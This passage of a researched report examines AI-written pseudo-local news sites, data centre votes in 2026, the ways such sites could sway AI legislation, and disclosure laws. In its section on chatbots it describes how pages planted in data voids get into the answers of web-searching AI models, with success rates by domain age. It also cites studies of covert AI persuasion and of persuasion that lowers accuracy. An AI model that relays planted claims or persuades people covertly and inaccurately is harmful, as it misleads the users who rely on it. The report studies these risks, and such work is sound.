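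Across the state line in Doña Ana County, the first announcement of Project Jupiter named BorderPlex but not OpenAI or Oracle, so the Las Cruces Sun-News mentioned neither company in its first article. Heath Haussamen, an independent journalist with his own website, did much of the later reporting and obtained records confirming that officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. Strangers in shops told him that he was the only one explaining the project. He told his readers that his wife, a state representative, supports it.

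Haussamen believes that at least some companies seek out news deserts because they expect less scrutiny there. "I think it's a fact," he told CJR, but he offered no company document, former employee or comparison of sites to support it. El Paso is a poor example for his theory because it has a daily newspaper, a non-profit newsroom, a business weekly and several broadcasters. None of them could get past Meta's secrecy. Such secrecy is common. Erik Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington found that at least 25 of 31 data centre projects in their Virginia sample involved nondisclosure agreements with local governments.

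There is better evidence that developers are moving to places with fewer people. Jeremy Solomon's company, Learnewable, uses AI to analyse local rules and public comments in every US county. He told Inside Climate News that developers were shifting towards less populated counties in the Upper Midwest, Colorado, Wyoming and Alaska, where they find fewer restrictions and simpler permits. These counties probably also have fewer reporters, so data centres could end up in news deserts even if no developer considered the local press. To test Haussamen's claim, researchers would have to compare counties with similar land, power supplies, taxes and populations but different amounts of local news.

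A pseudo-local site in such a place would still need readers. Several people in El Paso told CJR they got much of their news from Real FitFam El Paso, an Instagram page with nearly 700,000 followers. Anyone trying to influence the city would reach far more people through a page like that than through a new website.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on election day. CNBC described all of them as restrictions, but *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) found that 13 would have favoured data centres or expressed support for them. Voters rejected all 13 and approved 27 of the 28 restrictive measures, including five complete bans and 12 partial ones. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down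 an extra review for certain developments. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory.

More than half of the contests were in Ohio, where Trapnell (2026) counts 21 in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Conserve Ohio, which Ruddock describes as a bipartisan grassroots movement, supported charter changes in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Its co-founder Jessica Baker said several of the Ohio measures had won at least 70 per cent of the vote.

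These results are strong evidence that the industry's messages, disguised or not, had not won over the public in those places. They also fit the polls, including one by Bowling Green State University in October, in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

The results can't show that the messages had no effect, because nobody knows how the votes would have gone without them. If a campaign with a hidden sponsor shifted three voters in every hundred, a measure that would have passed with 73 per cent would pass with 70, and nobody would notice. The same shift could decide a close vote. Neither side's spending on the 41 measures appears to have been published, so the industry may have barely contested some of them.

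The 41 places are also not typical of the country. Residents who dislike a project are more likely to organize a petition or press their council for a vote, so local measures tend to appear where opposition is already strong. For the same reason, the results are not evidence that AI-generated Facebook posts turned people against data centres.

In many other places, residents never get a direct vote. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members who supported a data centre, but the city is still going ahead with it. In Henry County, Indiana, Commissioner Steve Dellinger claimed publicly that most of his constituents supported a project there. Jackson and Totoni report that opponents then obtained documents showing that more than 80 per cent of the messages he had received urged him to vote against it. People who write to a commissioner are not a representative sample, so Dellinger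 could have been right about the majority. The commissioners approved the rezoning by two votes to one, with Dellinger in favour.

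## What the cases share, and how such sites could distort AI policy

Investigators have documented six of the cases well enough to compare them. The table omits the data centre disputes because no one has found a pseudo-local site involved in any of them.

| Site | Owner | Interest served | Machine-written share | Audience | Disclosure | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric Media's network | Companies linked to Brian Timpone and Bradley Cameron | Clients and conservative causes | 97 per cent, from templates | 3.7 per cent of US adults visited any pink slime site around the 2020 election | Company named, funders mostly not | A false story about a school's grading spread nationally |
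| Mount Vernon News | Metric Media | Opponents of a solar farm; gas industry influence unproved | Unknown | An established paper's readers; no circulation figures | Sale was public; a major donor to the opposition went unreported | None proved; the state approved the project |
| DC Weekly | A Russian influence operation | Russian foreign policy | Most stories after September 2023 | Site unknown; tens of thousands repeated one story | None | Members of Congress repeated a false story |
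| Prism News | Prism Media, Tel Aviv | Advertising income | Effectively all | Very low on most sites; 7,400 Facebook followers in one county | Owner and use of AI | City officials spent part of a flood meeting on its errors |
| South Florida Standard | Drew Chapin | Search rankings, possibly for clients | Rewritten with AI; share not measured | About 44,000 visitors across 17 sites | None | None documented |
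| The Wire by Acutus | Unproved; probably run by Novus Public Affairs | Several industries and campaigns, including opponents of AI regulation | 69 per cent fully, 28 per cent partly | Almost none | None | Enquiries to a critic's clients |

A site's effect has little to do with how much of it is written by software. Prism's and Chapin's sites were almost entirely automated and mostly unread. The false stories from DC Weekly and Metric Media's West Cook News spread because people with their own followings repeated them, and the Mount Vernon News already had readers when Metric Media bought it.

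The operators also hid different things. Acutus named nobody, so an owner's name would have helped its readers. Residents of Mount Vernon already knew who owned their newspaper, but they needed to know who was funding the group it kept quoting.

Somebody uncovered all six cases in the table. The table would not include a careful operator with a better site, so the sites' poor record may partly reflect the carelessness of those who were caught.

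No one has shown that any of these sites changed a decision on AI. A site could do so in at least five ways, most of which require very few readers.

### Persuading readers

A site can try to win over the public directly. For that to work, a resident has to see an article about a bill, believe it, turn against the bill and then do something, such as write to a legislator. The main obstacle is that few people visit these sites.

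AI-written text can change the opinions of people who do read it. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 4,829 people, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. People who read a persuasive message from a language model changed their attitudes significantly more than those who didn't, even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Most people have thought much less about AI regulation, so their views on it are probably easier to shift.

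*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages customised for the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An operator who rewrites the same argument for every town might therefore gain little beyond making the site look local.

The messages in these experiments argued openly for a position, whereas most stories on a pseudo-local site look like ordinary reports. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, tested stories more like these. They worked with Focus Online, a large German news portal, and showed volunteers a copy of its homepage containing a true or false story about crime, unemployment, renewable energy or the gender pay gap. They presented the story to some people as news and to others as sponsored content from TruthExpress.de,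 an outlet they had invented.

In the crime experiment, 68.5 per cent of people who saw the true story as news said correctly that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 per cent of those who saw the false version, a gap of 33.3 percentage points. When the same stories came from the invented outlet, the gap was 23.7 points, about 70 per cent as large. But in all four experiments the stories had almost no effect on people's attitudes or policy preferences, whichever way they appeared.

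An unknown outlet could therefore probably spread a false fact about an AI bill much more easily than it could turn readers against the bill. That conclusion is tentative, because the policy questions were only loosely related to the stories. People who had read about crime rates, for example, gave their opinion on facial recognition in public places. Participants also saw only one story, once, and a site that repeated a claim about a particular bill for weeks might change more opinions.

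The largest persuasive effects in recent research come from conversations with chatbots. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found conversations more persuasive than a 200-word message. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven recent models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) had found that chatbots were not consistently more persuasive than persuasive material made by people. None of these results transfers easily to news sites, because readers can't raise objections and get a reply.

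The effects may also be smaller outside an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, a large shift for this kind of research. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion on a chat platform had little effect, even though the researchers had chosen models partly for their skill at finding chances to raise the issue. Someone who comes across a slanted story among school sports results is more like the platform's users than like a survey participant.

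Changing opinions is also different from getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, which found that chatbots could get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on behaviour, so a site that barely shifted opinion in a survey might still prompt people who already disliked a bill to write to their senator.

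Some evidence suggests that hiding the sponsor makes an article more persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot lowered people's agreement with a misconception by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After a strong message about the chatbot's political bias, the drop was 0.86 points, 28 per cent smaller. A reader who knew an industry was paying for an article might discount it in the same way, though nobody has tested this with a pseudo-local site.

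### Giving officials a false picture of local opinion

State legislators rarely have polls of their own districts on an AI bill, so they judge opinion from letters, meetings and the local press. A pseudo-local site could report opposition that hardly exists and urge readers to write in, while its sponsor adds letters written by software. The plan works if legislators take the coverage and letters as genuine public opinion and vote accordingly.

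Parts of this have happened outside AI policy. The supposed polls of Catholic voters on Metric Media's sites were answers from people who had clicked on Facebook advertisements. In the Crossroads Solar case in Ohio, some of the hostile comments apparently used false names. Nobody has connected those comments to a news site, and the board that rejected the project had other evidence of opposition.

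The best-known test of AI-written letters is now mostly of historical interest. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators on six issues, including gun control, education and taxes. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an early language model that the researchers had trained on the students' work, wrote the others. Response rates for the two kinds of letter differed by just 2 per cent overall, according to the researchers' Brookings account, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. On gun control and health policy, the rates were virtually the same.

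A reply shows that an office considered the letter worth answering, but it doesn't show that the legislator read it, let alone changed position. Some of the AI letters also contained obvious mistakes, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to be wary of letters without details about the district. That advice no longer works well, because a current model can easily add such details, and a pseudo-local site's archive would contain plenty of school and street names to use.

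Large campaigns used to be detectable because they repeated the same text. When the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received 21.7 million. One organized campaign produced more than 8 million of them, and a student on the other side produced 7 million. Only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, so the manipulation was easy to spot. A language model could have worded each comment differently.

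A sponsor can send letters without running a website, so the site is a small part of this method. The site adds an apparently independent report that the letters reflect real local opinion, which may matter to an aide who is unsure whether they do.

### Supplying articles for others to cite

A site with no readers of its own can still produce a headline for others to use. A lobbyist can hand the article to a legislator, a campaign can quote it in an advertisement, or another outlet can repeat it, and the new audience assumes the source is independent.

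DC Weekly's story about Zelensky's yachts reached Congress in roughly this way. In Knox County, the anonymous newspaper that arrived before the 2024 primary reprinted articles from the Mount Vernon News. People who know the media well can also be fooled. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* is a blog post by a writer who believed a story about a company that bought struggling newspapers and replaced their staff with AI. The story, published by an AI-generated site, seemed well sourced but was false.

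Falsely attributing weak material to experts can make it look fit to cite. Fortune (2026) investigated the Burke Institute, a self-described think tank that OpenAI linked to a Russian influence campaign. According to OpenAI, the institute's website carried dozens of articles with misattributed authors and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. One supposed author didn't know the site was using her name until Fortune contacted her. Other experts listed by the institute had died before it began. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank.

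Acutus was suited to this method because its articles were free to reprint, but no publisher is known to have used them. No published investigation describes a lobbyist or witness citing a pseudo-local site in a hearing on AI.

### Reaching people through search engines and chatbots

People who never visit a site may still get its claims from a chatbot. This is most likely when they ask about a subject with little reliable information, which researchers call a data void. For a claim to spread this way, the operator has to publish a page that search engines can find, the chatbot has to retrieve it, and the user has to accept the answer.

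Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* by inventing 56 claims, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They published one web page about each claim and, 25 days later, questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The study cost $1,080, and the planted page contributed to the answer or appeared among its sources in 31 per cent of 504 responses.

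The choice of website mattered most. Based on the researchers' counts, the rate was 56 per cent for pages on a domain more than six years old and 29 per cent for pages on new domains that they had submitted to Google. Pages on new domains that were left for search engines to discover did not appear in any answer. On these results, an operator who buys an established newspaper's domain has an advantage over one who sets up hundreds of new sites. Claims about recent events did better than other claims.

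Only 27 per cent of the answers that used or cited a planted page included any warning. The share was 16 per cent for neutrally worded questions and 41 per cent for sceptical ones. However, every question already contained the invented term or claim, so a real user would need to have heard it elsewhere first. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects with almost no reliable information, whereas an AI bill has an official text that a chatbot can find.

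Chatbots do better with false claims that fact-checkers have already examined. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test with NewsGuard in which six chatbots answered 30 questions about false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of search results. The AI summaries that search engines show above their results failed more often than either.

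Earlier tests were less encouraging. In 2024 NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about false stories from the Moscow operation behind The Boston Times and similar sites. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that 152 of the 570 answers repeated the claims outright and 29 repeated them with a disclaimer, a total of 32 per cent. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28 per cent of the time that January. The tests used different claims and scoring, so they don't show a reliable trend.

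The planted pages are probably a better guide than NPR's test to what could happen with a state AI bill. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every claim NPR used, and few people would do that for a false statement about one clause of a bill. Lawfare describes how stories from Storm-1516, the pro-Russian operation that imitates local papers, spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found about 130 disinformation sources in chatbots' answers on Russia and Ukraine. Two of the OpenAI models tested also cited at least one fact-checking source in about 89 per cent of chats, but for an obscure bill there might be no fact-check to cite.

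AI search tools evidently don't exclude pages just because they are machine-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four such tools, and a detector classified about 16 per cent of the cited sources as AI-generated. Honest publishers use AI too, so this figure doesn't measure the share of fake news sites.

The operators of Acutus added a file meant for language models, in which they described the site as "independent journalism" with a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". Nobody has shown that a chatbot cited the site.

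### Wearing down critics

An operator can also use a news site as an excuse to contact people. The operator uses software to send a critic loaded questions and to request comment from the critic's clients, advisers or employer. The critic has to spend time answering carefully, a nervous client may leave, and the critic may decide that campaigning isn't worth the trouble.

Acutus went further in this direction than any other site in the table. It sent enquiries to the clients of the AI safety campaigner John Sherman. It also named a former lieutenant governor who advises his non-profit, complaining that she "did not denounce the calls for violence". A commenter on Johnston's investigation wrote that Acutus had never corrected errors about PauseAI after hearing about them.

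It is much harder to tell whether any of this worked. The only sign that it did is Acutus's own report that one client no longer worked with Sherman, and that client may have left before the enquiry. No one has reported that Sherman or anyone else campaigned less as a result.

Real reporters also ask hostile questions and sometimes call a person's clients, often for good reasons. But they have limited time and an editor who can receive complaints, while software could question every witness on every AI bill in the country. Contacting people this way is also the riskiest method for the operator, since the email to Encode led to the exposure of Acutus.

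### A state bill, step by step

These methods could be combined. Suppose a nine-member state senate committee will vote in six weeks on a bill to require outside safety tests of the most powerful AI models. An industry group's vendor sets up the Alder Falls Ledger, named after the committee chair's home town. The Ledger falsely reports that the bill would force the town's hospital to switch off its appointment software. The bill applies only to the companies that develop the models.

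| Step | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|
| The Ledger publishes the claim among ordinary town news | Yes, on other subjects; Acutus attacked AI regulation without the town news |
| The vendor advertises the story on Facebook | Yes, for Metric Media's political stories |
| Some residents believe the claim about the hospital | Yes, in experiments with other false stories |
| Some of them turn against the bill | Only with openly persuasive messages, not with a fake local paper |
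| The chair receives letters from residents and from software | AI letters in an experiment; apparently faked comments in a solar case |
| A lobbyist gives the committee the article as local coverage | No |
| An aide asks a chatbot about the bill and gets the Ledger's claim | Only in tests with other planted claims |
| The Ledger's automated reporter contacts the employer of a doctor who plans to testify for the bill | Similar enquiries at Acutus |
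| The doctor withdraws | No |
| The chair weakens the bill because of the campaign | No |

The outcome depends on the chair, and the available evidence doesn't show what the chair would do. Five votes decide the matter in committee, so the Ledger would not have to persuade the whole state. But one call to the bill's sponsor would be enough to correct the claim about the hospital.

The campaign would therefore have its best chance when nobody had time to check. If the sponsor amended the bill the night before the vote, hardly anyone else would have written about the new wording, so an aide who asked a chatbot about it would run into a data void. But the Ledger is a new site, and Guerra and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots would miss it unless the vendor had made sure search engines indexed it.

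### The sceptical case

There are good reasons to doubt that such sites will matter much. Suppose that the chair's district has 100,000 adults and that 3.7 per cent of them read the Ledger's story. That is a generous assumption, because 3.7 per cent was the share who visited any pink slime site around the 2020 election. If the story reduced support for the bill by three percentage points among those readers, the bill would have about 111 fewer supporters. Few of them would write to the chair. Anand and colleagues' results also suggest that the real shift could be close to zero.

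Sponsors also have better ways to reach the public. Campaigns for AI or data centres have tried to buy space on TikTok creators' accounts and the front pages of real newspapers, both of which already have an audience. Plagiarism Today argues that AI-generated images and videos on social media are far more effective than a site like Acutus, which gave nobody a reason to visit. It offers no studies to support the comparison, but the AI-made Facebook images in the data centre disputes are consistent with it.

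Plagiarism Today adds that a better site would take more human work. That claim is less convincing now that Chapin can set up a complete site in 15 minutes. Finding readers is still hard, but Gizmodo reports that RuntimeWire, an AI-driven news site only a few months old, claimed more than 118,000 reads in a month.

Industries can also lobby openly, with far more money and direct access to officials. Those with such access have little need for fake local newspapers. The drug makers' group PhRMA spent a record $38.19 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Johnston, while seeking the reform of pharmacy benefit managers that Acutus supported only ten days before it became law. Leading the Future, which he describes as a $125 million super PAC, can back candidates who share its views on AI.

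These objections are convincing for public opinion but weaker for the other methods, which may need to reach only one legislator or one nervous client. A site that costs $10 can also be worth trying even if it almost always fails. And open lobbying sometimes fails, as the votes on data centres in November 2026 showed, so an industry that keeps losing in public may be more tempted to try covert methods.

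A site that hides its sponsor can also publish things the sponsor would not publish under its own name. An AI company could argue openly against a safety bill, but would have great difficulty explaining why it was asking a campaigner's clients whether they still wanted to work with him.

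## Laws that require funders to be named

No US federal law would have required Acutus to name whoever paid for its articles about AI. Several laws require political sponsors to identify themselves, but each covers a particular activity, such as election spending or meetings with legislators, and an article on a supposed news site usually falls outside it. The table gives the likely answers for three cases, and its last row supposes that the same events had happened in Europe.

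| Law | Metric Media | Mount Vernon News | Acutus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal campaign-finance law | Only for stories about federal candidates, and only without the press exemption | No; a solar permit is not a federal election | Only for stories about Senate candidates, and only without the press exemption |
| Federal lobbying law | No | No | No |
| A state law like New Mexico's | Possibly, for advertisements promoting stories about a bill | Not the paper, but probably the group it kept quoting | Probably not |
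| Foreign-agent registration | No known foreign backer | No known foreign backer | No known foreign backer |
| Federal rules on deceptive advertising | Not for political stories | Not for political stories | Not for political stories |
| Postal rules for periodicals | Not for websites | Possibly, for owners and paid articles | No |
| EU political advertising regulation | Yes for stories a client paid for, probably not for general grants | Only for paid articles, and perhaps not for a permit | Yes, if a client paid for articles about a bill |

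### Election law and the press exemption

US campaign-finance law covers money spent "for the purpose of influencing any election for Federal office". Political committees must report this spending and say in their advertisements who paid for them. Under the press exemption, a news story, commentary or editorial does not count as spending unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. Without it, a newspaper that endorsed a candidate might have to file reports like a campaign group.

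The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the law, decides whether the exemption applies by asking three questions:

1. Is the outlet a "press entity"? Neither the law nor the regulations define the term. The commission mainly asks whether the outlet regularly produces news or commentary, and it ignores the outlet's political views.
2. Does a party, committee or candidate own or control it? If so, the exemption covers only genuine news reports that form part of reasonably equal coverage of the opposing candidates.
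3. Was the outlet doing ordinary press work? The commission checks whether the material was available to the public and resembled what the outlet normally publishes.

The commission first had to consider Brian Timpone's companies after an Illinois resident, Kim Savage, complained in October 2016. The DuPage Policy Journal, an LGIS paper, had reprinted about 200 words that Tonia Khouri, a Republican candidate for Congress, had posted on Facebook. Dan Proft co-owned LGIS and also ran the Liberty Principles committees, one of which was a customer of Timpone's company Newsinator.

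The FEC wrote in its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2019) that it could not tell whether the exemption applied, because the record did not show who owned the companies. It dismissed the complaint anyway, nearly three years after receiving it, because it had no evidence that Khouri's campaign had requested or helped with the articles, and it thought two short articles cost too little to justify more work.

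The Illinois election board was stricter, finding three complaints against Liberty Principles justified and telling the committee to identify itself as the payer in future. Until autumn 2016, most of the papers' websites listed Liberty Principles as the funder of the print editions. By the time of the federal ruling, they listed only "advocacy groups who share our beliefs in limited government".

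Napoli (2025), in *Distinguishing Journalism from Political Influence Operations*, argues that the federal ruling rewards owners for obscuring how their companies are connected, since complainants can't compel people to hand over records as the commission can. He is right about the incentive, but the unclear ownership did not decide the case. The commission had no evidence of coordination, so it would have dismissed the main charge even if it had ruled that LGIS was not a press outlet. Such evidence may be easier to find now. A 2023 Washington Post investigation, which Napoli cites, found that Republican campaigns in Illinois were using a private online portal to request stories from about 30 LGIS sites.

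The FEC gave a clearer answer about Courier Newsroom, ruling in its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022) that Courier was a press entity. Americans for Public Trust, a watchdog group, had complained in 2020 that Courier was a Democratic political committee posing as a chain of local papers, and attached a memo in which Tara McGowan had proposed using news content to win over voters. The commission found that Courier hired experienced journalists, covered more than elections, and was not owned by a party, candidate or political committee. Its majority owner, Acronym, was a political non-profit, which is a different legal category. The vote was 6–0, according to the FEC's *MUR #7789*, and since neither party may hold more than three seats, members of both must have agreed.

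Napoli considers a look through the outlet's website a superficial test, though he doesn't argue that the Courier ruling was wrong. He would have the commission study what an outlet publishes over several months, at least where a political group controls it. Such a study could reveal patterns like the one he and Royal found on Metric Media's sites. In states where Donald Trump's supporters contested the 2020 result, the number of human-written stories jumped, and roughly three-quarters of them were about election fraud. The number fell by between 64 and 95 per cent once Congress had certified the result. Napoli also suggests that a press entity should devote at least half its budget or staff to journalism.

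Napoli writes that by January 2025 the commission had not addressed how AI-written stories should count. Having reporters helped Courier's case, while Acutus named no reporters. But the main test is whether an outlet publishes regularly, and software makes that the easiest requirement to meet.

The Federal Election Commission currently can't take enforcement action, which requires four votes. It lost its quorum on May 1, 2025. NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026) reported 195 pending cases that spring, and CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) found that the commission still had only two members in October. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that a Senate committee advanced two nominees to the full Senate on December 1. If the Senate confirms both and nobody leaves, the commission will have four members, all of whom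 must agree before it can penalize anyone.

### Why an article about an AI bill falls outside federal law

Even a fully staffed commission with a stricter test would have had no power over most of what Acutus published about AI. An article that attacks a bill does not try to elect anyone, so it isn't election spending, whoever paid for it. Telling New Yorkers to vote against Alex Bores because he had written an AI bill might count as election spending, since he was running for Congress.

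Federal lobbying law doesn't require disclosure of who funds pseudo-local news articles. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes organizations register when they pay people to contact members of Congress, their staff or senior officials. It excludes articles distributed to the public, and no one has to register just for urging the public to write to Congress. A lobbyist who hands a Senate aide an article from a pseudo-local site has to report the lobbying, but not who paid for the article.

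### New Mexico and grassroots lobbying

Some states regulate grassroots lobbying, which means getting the public to pressure officials. New Mexico's law applied to Elevate New Mexico, the group that used a stock model in its mailer for the Project Jupiter data centre. An organization that spends more than $2,500 in a year on "an advertising campaign for the purpose of lobbying" must register within 48 hours and later report its spending and name its contributors.

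A lawyer, Steve Roberts, incorporated Elevate in Virginia on January 13, 2026. Eighteen days later, New Mexico began taking public comments on air permits for two gas-fired power plants that would supply the data centre. Elevate's website offered visitors a prewritten comment to send to the state's environment secretary, and its mailers carried a code that linked to it. The department received about 7,155 comments, though nobody has published how many came through Elevate. Elevate did not disclose on the mailers who had paid for them. It refused to register, so the New Mexico State Ethics Commission sued on April 17 in *State Ethics Commission v. Elevate New Mexico* (2026).

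The two sides settled in August. The commission's director, Farris (2026), told legislators in *Updates on significant disclosure and nondisclosure cases* that Elevate had registered and disclosed $3,667,000 in contributions, all from Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the company behind the permit applications. Oracle, one of the data centre's developers, had run a similar campaign, and registered after the commission asked, without a lawsuit. It disclosed $3.44 million in spending, all of which went to the political consultants BrabenderCox, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle discloses $3.44 million in spending promoting Project Jupiter* (2026).

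This is the best recent evidence that a disclosure law can expose a front group. The supposedly civic group's only funder was the company that wanted the permits. But the information came out five months after the public comment period closed, too late for anyone reading the comments at the time. A resident would also have needed the commission's complaint to connect the obscure name Yucca Growth with BorderPlex.

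The filing also doesn't show what happened to most of the money. Elevate reported spending $419,478 on the lobbying campaign, about 11 per cent of what it had received. The law covers only that campaign, so Elevate may have spent the rest on other things or not at all.

Elevate's website still did not name anyone behind the group after the settlement, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Group that urged New Mexicans to support Project Jupiter discloses finances*. Roberts told Searchlight that Elevate had complied with all relevant laws and had agreed to file "in the spirit of good faith". Because the case settled, no judge decided whether the law covers a campaign about an agency's permit. The law's deadline for naming contributors is 15 days after a legislative session, which makes little sense for a permit the state might consider at any time of year. Farris has asked legislators to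 reconsider the wording so that it works for both branches of government.

The law would have been harder to apply to an imitation newspaper than to a mailer. New Mexico's definition of a lobbyist, in FindLaw's copy of the statute, excludes print, radio and television publishers while they distribute news or comment in the ordinary course of business. The exclusion doesn't mention websites, so an online operator could not be sure of being covered by it. Even without that protection, an article isn't clearly an "advertising campaign". Paying Facebook more than $2,500 to promote articles against a state bill probably would count as one, and Metric Media spends far more than that on Facebook nationally. Acutus is not known to have bought any advertising.

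The same law might have been more useful against Knox Smart Development, the group that the Mount Vernon News kept quoting in Knox County, Ohio. It covers "an individual who makes any representation as being an organization", which fits the group because its founder was its only member. Depending on the deadline, residents might have learned of Tom Rastin's donations months before the founder confirmed them under oath.

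New Mexico is not one of the stricter states. A scorecard by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, put it near the bottom for lobbying disclosure (cited in Farris, 2024).

### Foreign agents, disguised advertisements and the post

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 applies to people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the direction of a foreign government, company or individual. They must register with the Justice Department, report what they are paid and label their material. The act is meant to cover outlets like DC Weekly, but DC Weekly was part of a covert Russian operation that would not have registered, and US prosecutors can do little about operators who stay in Russia.

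The act is more useful against their partners in the United States. In September 2024 the Justice Department charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with conspiring to violate it by secretly funding a Tennessee company that published political videos. The threat of prosecution weakened in February 2025, when the attorney general limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

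The Federal Trade Commission has acted against fake news sites used to sell products, but not against political ones. In 2011 it took action against ten operators whose sites worked much like pseudo-local news sites, showing supposed reporters testing acai-berry diet products. The agency polices deceptive business practices, and courts give political speech far more protection than product advertising. A false report about an AI bill is therefore very unlikely to fall within the agency's powers, even if a company paid for it.

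A law in force since 1912 fits the Mount Vernon News better. It requires newspapers that use the reduced postal rate for periodicals to publish their owners' names regularly and mark paid articles as advertisements. If the News uses that rate and the Empowerment Alliance paid for its weekly column, the paper should have labeled the column an advertisement. But the payment is unproved, and the law doesn't apply to websites.

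### The EU's political advertising regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), which has applied in full since October 10, 2025, clearly covers campaigns about legislation. Its definition of political advertising includes messages that are likely and intended to influence a "legislative or regulatory process" at any level from the EU to a town, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a summary of the political deal behind the regulation. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that the rules apply to any medium and to sponsors based anywhere, as long as the advertisement runs in the EU.

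Each advertisement needs a label and a more detailed notice. The notice must include the sponsor, anyone who controls or pays for the sponsor, the amount spent and whether the money came from outside the EU, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). These details would tell a reader much more than a disclosure that AI wrote the article, which a separate EU law requires in some cases.

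Articles published under an outlet's editorial responsibility are exempt unless somebody else pays for them to be written or promoted. If a client had paid Acutus to attack an AI bill in Europe, the site would have had to name the client beside the article. The same would apply to a Metric Media story that a client had bought. A grant for "general operations", like those from DonorsTrust, isn't tied to a particular article, so it would probably stay hidden. Regulators would also need proof of payment, which nobody has found for Acutus.

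The biggest platforms, Meta and Google, responded by leaving the market. Meta called the requirements "unworkable" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) and stopped accepting advertisements of those kinds in the EU that October. The two companies' withdrawal removed much of the advertising that the law was supposed to make transparent.

*The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), by the monitoring group Who Targets Me, shows how much online political advertising disappeared. German parties and other political groups spent around €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. For the September 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, the parties did effectively no digital advertising. Who Targets Me argues that the change helped the far-right AfD because its rivals had advertised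 much more. The figures show that the other parties lost more advertising, but not that they lost votes as a result.

The platforms also enforce their own bans imperfectly. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures to enforce them during Hungary's election in April 2026. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found that politicians were still advertising on Meta in September 2026, though the company rejects such advertisements once someone points them out. A political advertisement that runs as an ordinary one presumably lacks the notice the law requires.

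The legal scholar van Drunen expected the EU's Political Advertising Regulation to give researchers new data through public advertising libraries and access requests. So far, less data is available than expected. The EU opened a pilot version of its own library on October 12, 2026, but using it is voluntary. The following month, the EU's commissioner for democracy met platforms and other interested parties to review early experience with the rules, as announced in the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

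No regulator appears to have used the regulation against a pseudo-local site. The platforms' bans might make such sites more attractive, because a sponsor who can no longer buy political advertisements on Facebook can still publish an article and encourage people to share it.

### Who reads the disclosures

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people look at these filings. Reporters and researchers use them, as the Tow Center did to trace Metric Media's funding. Most New Mexicans who know who funded Elevate probably learned it from a news story.

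A public filing is most useful where there are reporters to read it. In a county without a newspaper, a sponsor could report every dollar correctly and still remain unknown to the people it was trying to influence. A notice on the article would reach them directly, though its effect on readers of pseudo-local stories is untested.

### Objections to compelled disclosure

Americans have good reasons to be wary of laws that limit anonymity in politics. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its members' names, because the members faced reprisals. In 1995 it ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state their major donors' names, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential.

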